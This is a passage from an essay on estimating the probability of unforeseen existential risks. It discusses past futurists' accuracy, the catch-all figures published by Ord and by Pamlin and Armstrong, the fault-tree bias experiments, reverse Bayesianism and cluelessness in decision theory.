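Accuracy here leaves out the ambiguous cases. If they counted as wrong, Asimov would drop to 35% and Clarke to 40%.

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless, and that today's more careful forecasts about AI therefore deserve to be taken seriously.

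That may be right, but Arb measured only accuracy. Nobody counted the major developments that the three writers failed to mention, so a writer could be right about half his predictions and still have missed every important danger of the next fifty years. The scores are evidence that people can say true things about the distant future, but they don't show that a list of risks is anywhere near complete.

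A forecaster's score also depends heavily on who does the scoring. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the list behind that claim and put the figure at 7%. Arb agreed to downgrade one of Heinlein's hits, about an electronic brain that would control all aircraft, after a reader pointed out that autopilots did not fit his description. Organisations that review their own forecasts can be more lenient. One expert whom RAND consulted in 1964 expected people to breed intelligent apes and sea mammals for menial work. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* partly excuses this by noting that armed forces were already training marine mammals to detect mines.

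The evidence on whether to ask experts is mixed. Wise found that expertise in a particular field made no difference to accuracy, while Luu found that the best predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier errors. But Luu picked those predictors from memory after every futurist in an independently chosen set had done badly, so Wise's comparison is probably fairer. Wise's finding is at least a reason to include some outsiders when drawing up a list.

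Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a past trend will continue. In the 1960s the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, forecast life in the year 2000, and scorers later judged about 45% of its technology forecasts accurate. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, attributes some of the failures to the expectation that transport and energy would keep changing as fast as they had in previous decades. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and by 1969 they could do it in six hours by jumbo jet. Thirty years later, apart from more comfortable seats, the flight was essentially the same.

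### What the record says about this century

Hindsight makes some misses on old lists look more careless than they were. Townes acknowledges that few people in 1937 would have written a better report. Anyone scoring a list can reduce this problem by asking what evidence was available at the time. By that standard, the committee should have found antibiotics but can't be blamed for omitting the laser.

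The old lists that people still read are also an unrepresentative sample. Wells's list survived because he was famous, and Rutherford's remark because it was so wrong. Karnofsky tried to avoid selecting for accuracy by choosing writers known for their fiction, but a novelist whose science soon looked ridiculous might never have become one of the "Big Three". Scoring every list of a given type from a given period would be better. Sutherland and colleagues did this on a small scale when they followed up all 15 topics from the 2009 conservation scan.

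The present-day list of risks used to judge past lists may itself be wrong. Ord's scientists of 1930 fail partly because they would have omitted engineered pandemics and AI takeover, which are still forecasts. Humanity has survived 2,000 centuries without an asteroid ending it, so estimates of the asteroid risk are low. New technologies have no such record, so some of them may look more dangerous than they are. If so, the scientists of 1930 missed less than it seems.

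Even if we had perfect answers, the twentieth century would be only one case. The transistor, the computer and AI could count as three misses, but they belong to one line of development, and a committee that had foreseen the first might have foreseen the rest. There is also reason to expect a better result this time, because hardly anyone in 1930 studied threats to humanity as a subject, whereas the MIT repository alone draws on 74 documents about AI. On the other hand, research may be about to speed up enormously, which could make risks harder to foresee. The record is good evidence that a long-range list will miss something important, but it is too thin to support a precise miss rate for AI.

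The 1930 example is more useful for judging how often to revise a list. If the scientists of 1930 had updated their list every ten years, they could have added fission in 1940 (five years before the first bomb), AI by 1960 and engineered pandemics by 1970. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, compilers would have to revise their lists every year to keep up equally well.

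## Putting a probability on the unforeseen

Very few people have published a probability for risks that nobody has yet described. When Rowe and Beard surveyed estimates of existential risk in 2018, they found only one source with a figure for unknown risks. Ord published another in 2020. The two figures differ about thirtyfold, and both are guesses. The overlap between lists of risks helps to estimate how many risks are missing, but not how dangerous they are. People have proposed several other ways to reach a figure, all of them weak, but they fail for different reasons, so it is worth trying more than one.

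### The published figures

Ord gives unforeseen man-made risks a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gives engineered pandemics the same figure, and only AI, at 1 in 10, is higher. The entries in Ord's table add up to 19%, so unforeseen risks make up about 18% of the sum. He also gives "other" man-made risks a separate entry, at 1 in 50. Someone whose list contains only Ord's nine named risks should put both entries in the catch-all, which would then hold 5.3%, or 28% of the sum.

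*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are neither precise nor completely objective, and are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The share of the sum that comes from unforeseen risks could therefore vary widely. If the other entries stayed the same, it would be 6% if unforeseen risks had a probability of 1%, and 39% if they had a probability of 10%.

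The earlier figure comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), which estimates the chance that each risk causes a disaster large enough to destabilise society worldwide, and the chance that it has an "infinite impact", in which civilisation never recovers or humanity dies out. For "unknown consequences" over the next century, the estimates are 5% and 0.1%. The table compares Pamlin and Armstrong's figures for infinite impact with Ord's for existential catastrophe.

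| Risk | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |

The estimates nearly agree on asteroids, where astronomers have good data, but differ by a factor of more than 300 on engineered diseases. So the gap on unforeseen risks probably reflects a general disagreement about how dangerous new technology is. Relative to engineered diseases, Pamlin and Armstrong are more worried about unforeseen risks than Ord is. They rate unforeseen risks ten times as likely as engineered diseases to end in catastrophe, while Ord rates the two equally likely.

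Differences in scope don't explain the gap. Pamlin and Armstrong's category is broader than Ord's because it includes far-fetched dangers that somebody has already described, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile or computer games so addictive that people die rather than stop playing. That should make their figure higher than Ord's.

Their two figures also imply that only one in 50 of these unknown disasters would be permanent. For known risks, the implied share ranges from one in 50,000 for natural pandemics to all cases for AI. They expect that an AI able to do so much damage would be beyond control. If a tenth of unknown disasters were as sure to be permanent as those caused by AI, their 0.1% estimate would rise to about 0.6%. If two thirds were, the estimate would match Ord's.

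Neither figure rests on much evidence. Pamlin and Armstrong describe theirs as experts' best guesses and cite a single source, a 2008 survey. They call all their estimates placeholders and warn that some may change by orders of magnitude. Ord's figure is one person's judgement, though a careful one.

### Extrapolating from past discoveries

Dickens looks at the order in which people discovered the risks. In Ord's table, the dangers that have always existed, such as asteroids, are mostly the smallest. Nuclear war and climate change are larger, and the largest depend on technology that is still developing. If the pattern continues, future inventions will bring risks worse than any on today's lists. *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, an essay for the technology think tank IEET, supports this prediction on the grounds that more powerful technologies can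 do more damage through their unintended effects. Dickens finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident in it.

Dickens does not turn the pattern into a probability, but a rough calculation is possible. Between 1930 and 2020, scientists recognised two risks that Ord puts at 1 in 30 or higher, AI and engineered pandemics. That is a rate λ of about 2.2 per century. Suppose each further risk of this kind has a chance r = 1/30 of causing a catastrophe for every century in which it is possible, and becomes possible a time L (measured in centuries) after its discovery. Risks discovered early in the century have longer to do harm than those discovered late. Adding up over all discovery dates gives an expected risk for the century of

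λ × r × (1 − L)² / 2

If new risks are dangerous as soon as people discover them, L is zero and the result is 3.7%, close to Ord's figure. If they take 60 years to become dangerous, the result is 0.6%. If AI compresses a century of research into the first decade, almost all the new risks arrive early and have most of the century to do harm, so the result could be as high as 2.2/30, or about 7%.

The agreement with Ord is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation uses Ord's own judgement of how large the risks are. The calculation also relies on only two discoveries, which by the usual statistics for rare events are compatible with any rate from about 0.3 to 8 per century. Even with no delay, the result could therefore be anywhere between 0.5% and 13%.

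One objection is that recent risks look large only because humanity lacks the long record of surviving them that lowers the estimates for asteroids. Dickens replies that some recent dangers are demonstrably real, since the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. But these near misses are evidence that a war could start, not that it would end humanity's prospects, and Ord puts the chance of nuclear war doing that at only 1 in 1,000.

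Evidence can't lower a risk estimate until it arrives. Suppose someone thinks a new technology is equally likely to carry a 10% risk of catastrophe per decade or a 0.1% risk. Their overall estimate is the average, about 5% per decade. After three decades without a catastrophe, it would still be 4.3%, and it would take about 220 years without one to make the lower figure ten times as likely as the higher one. People in 2070 may reasonably worry less about new technology than people do now, but that wouldn't make today's estimate foolish.

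The objection is stronger against the starting odds. Inventors have produced many technologies since 1930, but only a few appear in Ord's table. If only one new technology in a hundred carries the 10% risk, the average risk from each technology falls from 5% to 0.2% per decade, though there will be many new technologies.

Another objection is that the known categories are broad enough to contain most undiscovered risks. A new way for AI to cause a catastrophe, for example, would still come under AI. This is partly right. Nuclear winter was discovered after nuclear war was already a known risk, so it fit an existing category. But a list of risks from 1930 would have had no category for AI. Some of the probability of unforeseen events is therefore already counted in the named categories, and the catch-all should cover only the rest.

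The objection Dickens takes most seriously is that superintelligent AI may matter more than any unknown technology. Such an AI could take control of the future or protect people from later dangers. Either way, unforeseen risks would have less time to matter. If this happened halfway through the century, the 3.7% above would fall to 0.9%. But the AI could also speed up dangerous inventions in the years before it made anyone safe.

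Finally, later generations may protect themselves better. According to Dickens, this is Ord's main reason for not choosing a higher figure, given in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If most unforeseen risks depend on future technology, they will arrive when governments take such dangers more seriously. This is a fair reason to lower the probability but not to neglect the problem, since people may be safer later only because somebody starts the work now. The argument also depends on institutions having decades to improve, which they would not have if the technology arrived within ten years.

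### Subtracting the listed risks from a total

Someone who could estimate the total risk from all sources could subtract the listed risks and assign the remainder to the catch-all. This method is fragile, as Ord's estimates show. Ord puts the total at 1 in 6, and the ten entries in the table other than unforeseen risks add up to 15.7%. That leaves 1% for unforeseen risks, instead of the 3.3% Ord gives them. With a total of 1 in 5, the remainder would be 4.3%, and with 1 in 7 it would be negative.

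Ord's figures are rough and need not add up exactly, so this doesn't mean he made a mistake. But the remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, and a modest error in either can exceed it. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates have the same problem. Armstrong has said that putting the risk of extinction below 5% would be wildly overconfident. Their named risks other than AI add up to less than 0.04%, so AI and unknown risks would have to account for nearly all of that 5%. Because the risk from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, subtraction can't show how much of the 5% comes from unknown risks.

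The method also needs a total that does not itself come from adding up a list. Two arguments try to supply one:

- The doomsday argument holds that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so humanity probably doesn't have an enormously long and populous future.
- The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien life when it seems that it could easily have arisen. One explanation is that intelligent species destroy themselves before they spread through space. The more likely this explanation, the higher the total risk to humanity, including risks that nobody has thought of.

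Pamlin and Armstrong mention a 2013 paper on the Fermi paradox which showed that an advanced civilisation could travel between galaxies fairly easily. That makes the lack of any sign of other civilisations stranger, and self-destruction somewhat more probable. But they consider bounding the risk this way very speculative, and the paradox has many other possible explanations. Philosophers also dispute the doomsday argument. Estimating unforeseen risk by subtracting the known risks from the total would require a total for the coming century that is accurate to within a percentage point or better, and neither argument provides one.

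### What humanity's survival rules out

Humanity's long survival is much better evidence about natural risks, including those that nobody has identified. If the total natural risk were r per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be

(1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰

If natural extinction risk were 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about 2 in a billion. At 0.15% per century, it would be 5%. Humanity's survival record is therefore hard to reconcile with a natural risk much above 0.15% per century, which is less than a twentieth of Ord's figure for unforeseen man-made risks. Leaving undiscovered natural dangers out of the catch-all estimate for unforeseen risks would not change it much.

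People would find that their ancestors had survived however dangerous the past had been, because if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to study the record. The fossil record of other species is a useful check because it includes species that died out.

The record doesn't give the same reassurance about technology. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. Even if man-made risks had a 1 in 6 chance of ending humanity each century, humanity would have an 83% chance of surviving the first century. Our survival since 1945 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons and no evidence about the risk from machines that haven't been built.

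### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Experts may have good reasons to call a danger extremely improbable, but those reasons can be mistaken. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere concluded that it would not. According to Pamlin and Armstrong, the physicists still ended their report by calling further work highly desirable because the subject was so complex.

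Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula, which they apply to the claim that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the quoted figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

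Plenty of evidence shows that people underestimate how often they are wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews studies of how people judge risks. In one, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. In another, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. These error rates are a good reason to distrust odds of a billion to one, though they don't carry over directly from quiz answers to reviewed scientific arguments.

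Several independent arguments for safety are better than one. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But arguments often share an assumption and can then fail together. Slovic and colleagues mention a similar failure in equipment at the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

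The formula also applies to the claim that a list is nearly complete. Suppose a compiler accepts Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% for unforeseen risks but thinks there is a 20% chance that Ord's 3.3% is nearer the truth. The compiler's own figure should be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3.3% ≈ 0.7%

To stay below 0.2%, the compiler would have to be about 97% sure that Ord is wrong, which would be hard to justify when so little supports either figure.

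People can misuse this reasoning, because nobody has data on how likely disaster is when a given argument fails, and a large enough guess can make anything look alarming. The extra probability from a flaw in the case for the collider's safety also belongs under colliders, and it goes in the catch-all only if colliders are not on the list.

### Why people give the catch-all too little

Even with a good method, people who look at a list tend to underrate what is missing from it. In the classic demonstration, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the causes in a fault tree, a branching diagram of what can go wrong. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students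 saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned all the students that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

"All other problems" grew by much less than the share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches, so the students had not fully allowed for what was left out. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

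| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", shortened tree | What it should have been | Share of missing probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

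The figures for the full tree come from 93 students and 13 mechanics. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% for students with the same tree, although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

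The experiment shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was right, because the estimates were not compared with records of actual breakdowns. People with the full tree may have assigned too much probability to the named causes. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made people judge it more important, so adding detail to a list can distort estimates too.

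In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This is a problem for estimating unlisted risk by subtracting the listed part from the total, because a short list may lower the estimate of the total too.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the bias. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure whether a cause belongs under "all other" or a named branch, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's supposed source, and separately watched people produce causes and sort them into categories. Failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories made it worse wherever the designers could not remove the ambiguity. Trust in the tree explained none of the bias.

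A note saying "this list is not exhaustive" will therefore probably help little, and the students had in effect already read one. Asking people to think of missing risks before they give a number, and agreeing on what each heading includes, should help more. These steps can do only a limited amount for unforeseen risks, because people can't recall a danger that no one has thought of.

These results justify a higher upper limit for the catch-all, but not a fixed multiplier to correct for the bias. In the three groups, the right figure for "all other" was between two and just over three times the figure people gave, but the researchers had removed familiar causes that explained about half of all failures. Nobody knows what share of AI risk is missing from a list.

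### From several estimates to a range

A group that needs a figure can combine these methods.

1. Fix the outcome, the period and the list. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for climate change covers 200 years while their others cover 100, and readers can easily miss such a difference. The period matters a great deal for AI. If Ord's 1 in 30 were spread evenly over the century, the next decade would get about 0.3%, but a burst of research could put much of it there.

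2. Ask everyone to write down possible omissions privately. Add the plausible ones to the list with their own probabilities, so that what remains in the catch-all is mostly unforeseen.

3. Estimate the remainder in several ways. The methods above give these results for an existential catastrophe within a century:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Discovery rate, with 60 years before a new risk becomes dangerous | 0.6% |
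| Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, with a 20% chance that Ord's is right | 0.7% |
| Ord's total minus the other entries | 1% |
| Discovery rate, with no delay | 3.7% |
| Discovery rate, with a century of research in a decade | 7% |

4. Report the range, here 0.6% to 7%, and take a weighted average if a decision needs one number. With equal weights the average is 2.6%. Since three of the five estimates rest on the same two discoveries, it is fairer to count them together as one method, which gives 1.8%. A central figure of about 2% seems reasonable.

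5. Test the group for the bias in the car experiment. Give half its members a list without three well-known risks and compare their catch-all with that of the other half. If they move only a third of the missing probability, the group should trust its own instincts less and look harder at the upper end of the range.

The result of the fourth step depends on which average the group uses. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean (for two estimates, the square root of their product), which stops one high estimate from dominating. For Ord's 3.3% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1%, the geometric mean is 0.6% and the ordinary average is 1.7%. The ordinary average is right when each estimate assumes that a particular account of the world is true, for the same reason that the formula for flawed arguments adds its two terms. High estimates then count heavily unless the group has reason to give them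 little weight.

The range is wide, but it rules out the common practice of listing risks without a catch-all category, which amounts to setting the probability of unforeseen risks at zero. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is about right, none of these methods gives a catastrophe from unforeseen risks a higher probability than one from AI.

### Keeping new mechanisms out of the catch-all

A group can easily count the same unforeseen event twice, once under a named risk and again in the catch-all. Suppose it puts AI catastrophe at 10%, engineered pandemics at 3% and the catch-all at 4%, for a total of 17%. The members then explain that half of their 4% came from worrying that AI might go wrong in some way nobody has described.

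The right correction depends on how they arrived at the 10%. If they asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by any route, the 10% already includes undiscovered routes, so they should cut the catch-all to 2%, which lowers the total to 15%. If they instead added up known mechanisms, such as a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, the 10% leaves out undiscovered ones, so they should move 2 points from the catch-all to the AI entry. That raises the AI entry to 12% and keeps the total at 17%.

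To decide where a vague worry belongs, the group can imagine that the catastrophe has happened and ask which heading a historian would file it under. A disaster caused by a strange new failure in AI training would go under AI. One caused by a technology that AI helped invent is harder to place, but the group can file it under either heading as long as it uses the same rule when it estimates both.

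The discovery-rate estimates above need no such correction, because they count only risks that were new headings when people recognised them. They exclude discoveries like nuclear winter, which revealed a new mechanism within a known risk. Intuitive estimates usually do need the correction, since few people distinguish between the two kinds of surprise. The risk register should therefore record whether each entry's probability includes undiscovered mechanisms. Otherwise, an editor who later adds a new mechanism will not know whether the probability already allowed for it.

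## How to reason about possibilities not yet conceived

A group that has given its catch-all a probability still needs to know how to change its other probabilities when somebody discovers a new risk, and how good or bad to expect an action's undiscovered effects to be. Philosophers and economists have a workable answer to the first question but still disagree about the second.

### What expected-utility theory takes for granted

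In standard decision theory, a person should choose the action with the highest expected value, called expected utility. The theory assumes that the person already has a complete set of possibilities.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), give the example of an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep pulling the plants up by hand, and she is 90% confident that the moth will eat the cactus. Suppose eradication is worth 100, a wasted release costs 10, and carrying on by hand counts as zero. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of

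0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89

But she has not considered that the moth might also eat native plants. If that has a 20% chance of happening and would reduce utility by 500, the expected utility falls by 100, to −11, and she should carry on by hand. In the 1920s a moth wiped out the cactus in Australia, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests with imported species ended badly.

Decision theory gives the conservationist no way to notice the gap. It tests whether beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether someone would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and her beliefs pass. New evidence may not help either. The omitted possibility in effect has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

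What she needs is awareness growth, which means coming to conceive of a possibility she had not considered. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, built a model of how this changes a decision. In their model, a possible state of the world specifies one consequence for every available action, so with c consequences and f actions there are

cᶠ

states. Two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4. A third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, adding five states alongside the old four. A third action raises it to 2³ = 8 by splitting each old state in two. Columbus's voyage had a new consequence, since he could not have included an unknown continent among the possible results. The first nuclear chain reaction was a new action, a different way to produce electricity and explosions, which people already knew about.

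Karni and Vierø also consider links between actions and consequences that people had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not know that mosquitoes carried yellow fever, or that mosquitoes were breeding in the bowls. Both the action and the disease were familiar, so a list of actions and a list of consequences would each have looked complete.

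### Changing the old probabilities

Karni and Vierø's rule for awareness growth is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If P is the probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In reverse Bayesianism, people who add a new possibility take its probability from the existing ones, in proportion to how likely each already seemed. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which people rule out a possibility and share its probability among the rest in the same proportions.

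Suppose a group is asking what would cause the next catastrophe, and it gives one risk a probability of 75% and another 25%. It then thinks of a third risk and gives it 10%. The first two probabilities each fall by a tenth, to 67.5% and 22.5%, so the first risk is still three times as likely as the second. The group has to estimate the 10% from whatever it knows about the new risk, because the rule does not determine it.

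A group with a catch-all can instead take the new risk's share out of the catch-all. Suppose it starts with 60% on one risk, 20% on another and 20% on the catch-all. If it gives the new risk 10%, the catch-all falls to 10%. The first two risks stay at 60% and 20%, so the ratio between them is still three to one.

The difference matters more when a list gives the chance that each catastrophe will happen at all. Suppose a group puts AI takeover at 10%, engineered pandemics at 3% and no catastrophe at 87%, then discovers a risk that it puts at 2%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the group multiplies its old figures by 0.98, giving 9.8%, 2.9% and 85.3%. Most of the new risk's probability comes from "no catastrophe", so the total risk rises from 13% to 14.7%. If the group had held 4% in a catch-all from the start, the new risk's 2% would have come out of the catch-all, and the total would have stayed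 at 17%.

### When the discovery is also evidence

Reverse Bayesianism fails when a new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone who sees their partner enter a best friend's house after claiming to be working late that evening. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although both were among the original possibilities.

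An example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows the problem. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion 50% each. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give that 10%. Reverse Bayesianism would make the figures 45% for heads, 45% for a lion and 10% for Stonehenge. But the coin is still fair, so heads must stay at 50% and the lion must fall to 40%.

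The same thing happens with risks. The discovery of nuclear winter gave people a reason to raise their estimate of the chance that nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, but no reason to raise their estimate for engineered pandemics. Keeping the old ratio between the two estimates would have been a mistake.

Defenders of the rule can say that in such cases people first become aware of a possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learn something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that would justify the second change. They conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs must stay the same. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since loosened the original model so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities.

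Steele and Stefánsson are probably right that rationality does not require the rule, but the two steps are still a good procedure for revising a list. A compiler can first scale down the probabilities of the old entries in proportion, or take the new probability from the catch-all, and then ask whether the discovery makes each old entry more or less likely. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio between two old possibilities holds when the discovery favours neither.

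They also have doubts about the catch-all, because "everything else" seems to make sense only to someone who can grasp the full range of possibilities, and nobody can. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), replies that catch-alls are not defective, and that awareness growth means learning to tell apart possibilities that one had lumped together. A list of existential risks largely avoids the dispute because it defines its catch-all by the outcome. People can understand "humanity loses its long-term potential through a cause not on this list" without being able to name the cause. Steele and Stefánsson accept a modest catch-all of this sort, which covers whatever a person suspects they have left out.

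### Expecting to discover something

People often know they will think of new possibilities, though they can't say which. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this should affect what people believe now. If someone expects to become aware of more possibilities without becoming confused or biased, their present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

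Suppose a group estimates the total risk of catastrophe at 13% and plans to spend a year searching for new dangers. It thinks the search is equally likely to find nothing serious, which would lower its estimate to 12%, or to find a new danger, which would raise it to 18%. The average is 15%, so its estimate should already be 15%. Otherwise it would sell a bet on catastrophe today for less than it expects the bet to be worth in a year. A group whose total rises with each edition of its list should suspect that it allows too little for dangers not yet on the list.

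History gives some reason to expect such discoveries. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, when their evidence supported equally well a theory that they had not conceived and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It undermines any conclusion reached by eliminating other explanations, since the true explanation may be one that nobody considered.

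Reassurance often depends on elimination, though a list of risks usually does not. "We checked every way this could go wrong and found none" is only as reliable as the list of possibilities people checked. Some critics of Stanford answer that science now has far more people exploring far more ideas than in Darwin's day. That is a fair reason to expect fewer gaps in well-studied subjects, but it helps less with technologies that nobody has built.

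*A New Doomsday Argument* (Torres, 2016) goes further and suggests that some dangers may be permanently beyond human understanding, as a supernova is beyond a chipmunk's. Torres infers that people should raise their estimates of total risk, speed up science, and create a superintelligence that could recognise dangers humans cannot. Whether speeding up science helps depends on which parts of it speed up. In Torres's example, a dangerous collider experiment is planned for six years from now, but the theory that would reveal the danger is ten years away. Faster theory would help, but if all of physics sped up equally, the experiment would still come first. A danger nobody can ever conceive of gives people no reason to prefer one action to another unless they know which action makes it more likely.

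### What the catch-all is worth

In a list of existential risks, everything in the catch-all is bad by definition. But an action to reduce those risks can have unforeseen effects, good or bad, and someone choosing between actions has to put a value on those effects.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a case where this is hard to avoid. Solar radiation management would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanoes do naturally. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. Suppose that, compared with not deploying it:

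- there is a 70% chance that it works as planned, which is worth 100;
- there is a 20% chance that it causes severe smog, which costs 50;
- there is a 10% chance that it does something nobody has thought of, with an average value of x.

The expected value of deployment is then

0.7 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 + 0.1x = 60 + 0.1x

This is positive as long as x is above −600. A policymaker who accepts the other figures but refuses to deploy must expect the unforeseen effects to be at least six times as bad as success would be good. Steele and Stefánsson similarly infer how someone values the unknown from that person's choices. Someone who maximises expected value can therefore still be cautious about unforeseen effects, by giving x a very negative value.

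Unforeseen effects matter to a decision only if they differ between the options. Somebody choosing a pension can ignore the chance that a meteorite kills everyone, because it would ruin every pension equally. Not deploying also has unforeseen effects, since a hotter planet may behave in ways climate scientists have not predicted. So x has to measure how much better or worse the unforeseen effects are with deployment than without it, and it could be positive.

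One way to estimate x is to infer it from a person's choices. Karni and Vierø (2014) show how these can reveal the value the person places on consequences that nobody can describe and that may not even exist. But that value may simply measure how much the person likes surprises, which is a sensible basis for some personal choices but a poor one for climate policy. Steele and Stefánsson prefer evidence from similar cases. If the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have mostly disrupted nature and society, a policymaker has some reason to make x negative. But the record also contains welcome surprises, and the estimate depends on which technologies count as similar.

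### Whether unknown effects cancel out

One way around the problem is to set x at zero. If nobody knows whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad, perhaps good and bad effects are equally likely and cancel out on average, so people could decide based on the foreseeable effects alone.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that unknown effects cancel out in expectation for some decisions but not others. Leaving home a minute late may change who meets whom, and so which children are born, but there is no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. With complex cluelessness, people have real reasons to expect both good and bad results and no way to weigh them. Paying for malaria nets saves lives, which also affects population and economic growth for generations. Each of these effects could help or harm the people who come later, so assuming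 that the benefits and harms are equal would be a guess.

DiGiovanni's EA Forum post *Cluelessness* (2026) makes a further objection to cancelling. Discovering a new consequence should change someone's expectations about those still undiscovered, so the good and bad ones no longer balance. If researchers found that the reflective particles disrupted rainfall, for example, they would have reason to suspect further harm to the weather. But this shows only that the balance may not last. By Steele and Stefánsson's own principle, the possible later changes should average out to the present estimate. DiGiovanni's better objection is that an estimate of zero is arbitrary, because nothing in the evidence favours it over −300 or +200.

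DiGiovanni builds this into a general argument about impartial altruism, which counts the consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. In this argument, an impartial reason to prefer one action over another has to be a reason to think that a fully informed version of oneself would give the first a higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that everyone understands the total consequences too coarsely to have an impartial reason to prefer any action over any other.

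*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) formalizes this by replacing the single expected value with a range that covers every plausible way of filling in the unknown. One action is better than another only if it does better under all of them. If x could plausibly be anywhere from −3,000 to +1,000, the value of deploying the particles runs from −240 to +160, so the method cannot rank deploying against not deploying. DiGiovanni reaches the same result for an example of AI safety work, which is good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others.

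One reason for such wide ranges is what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, ideas that would reverse a plan rather than adjust it. DiGiovanni points out that altruists have already found several, which suggests that more remain to be found.

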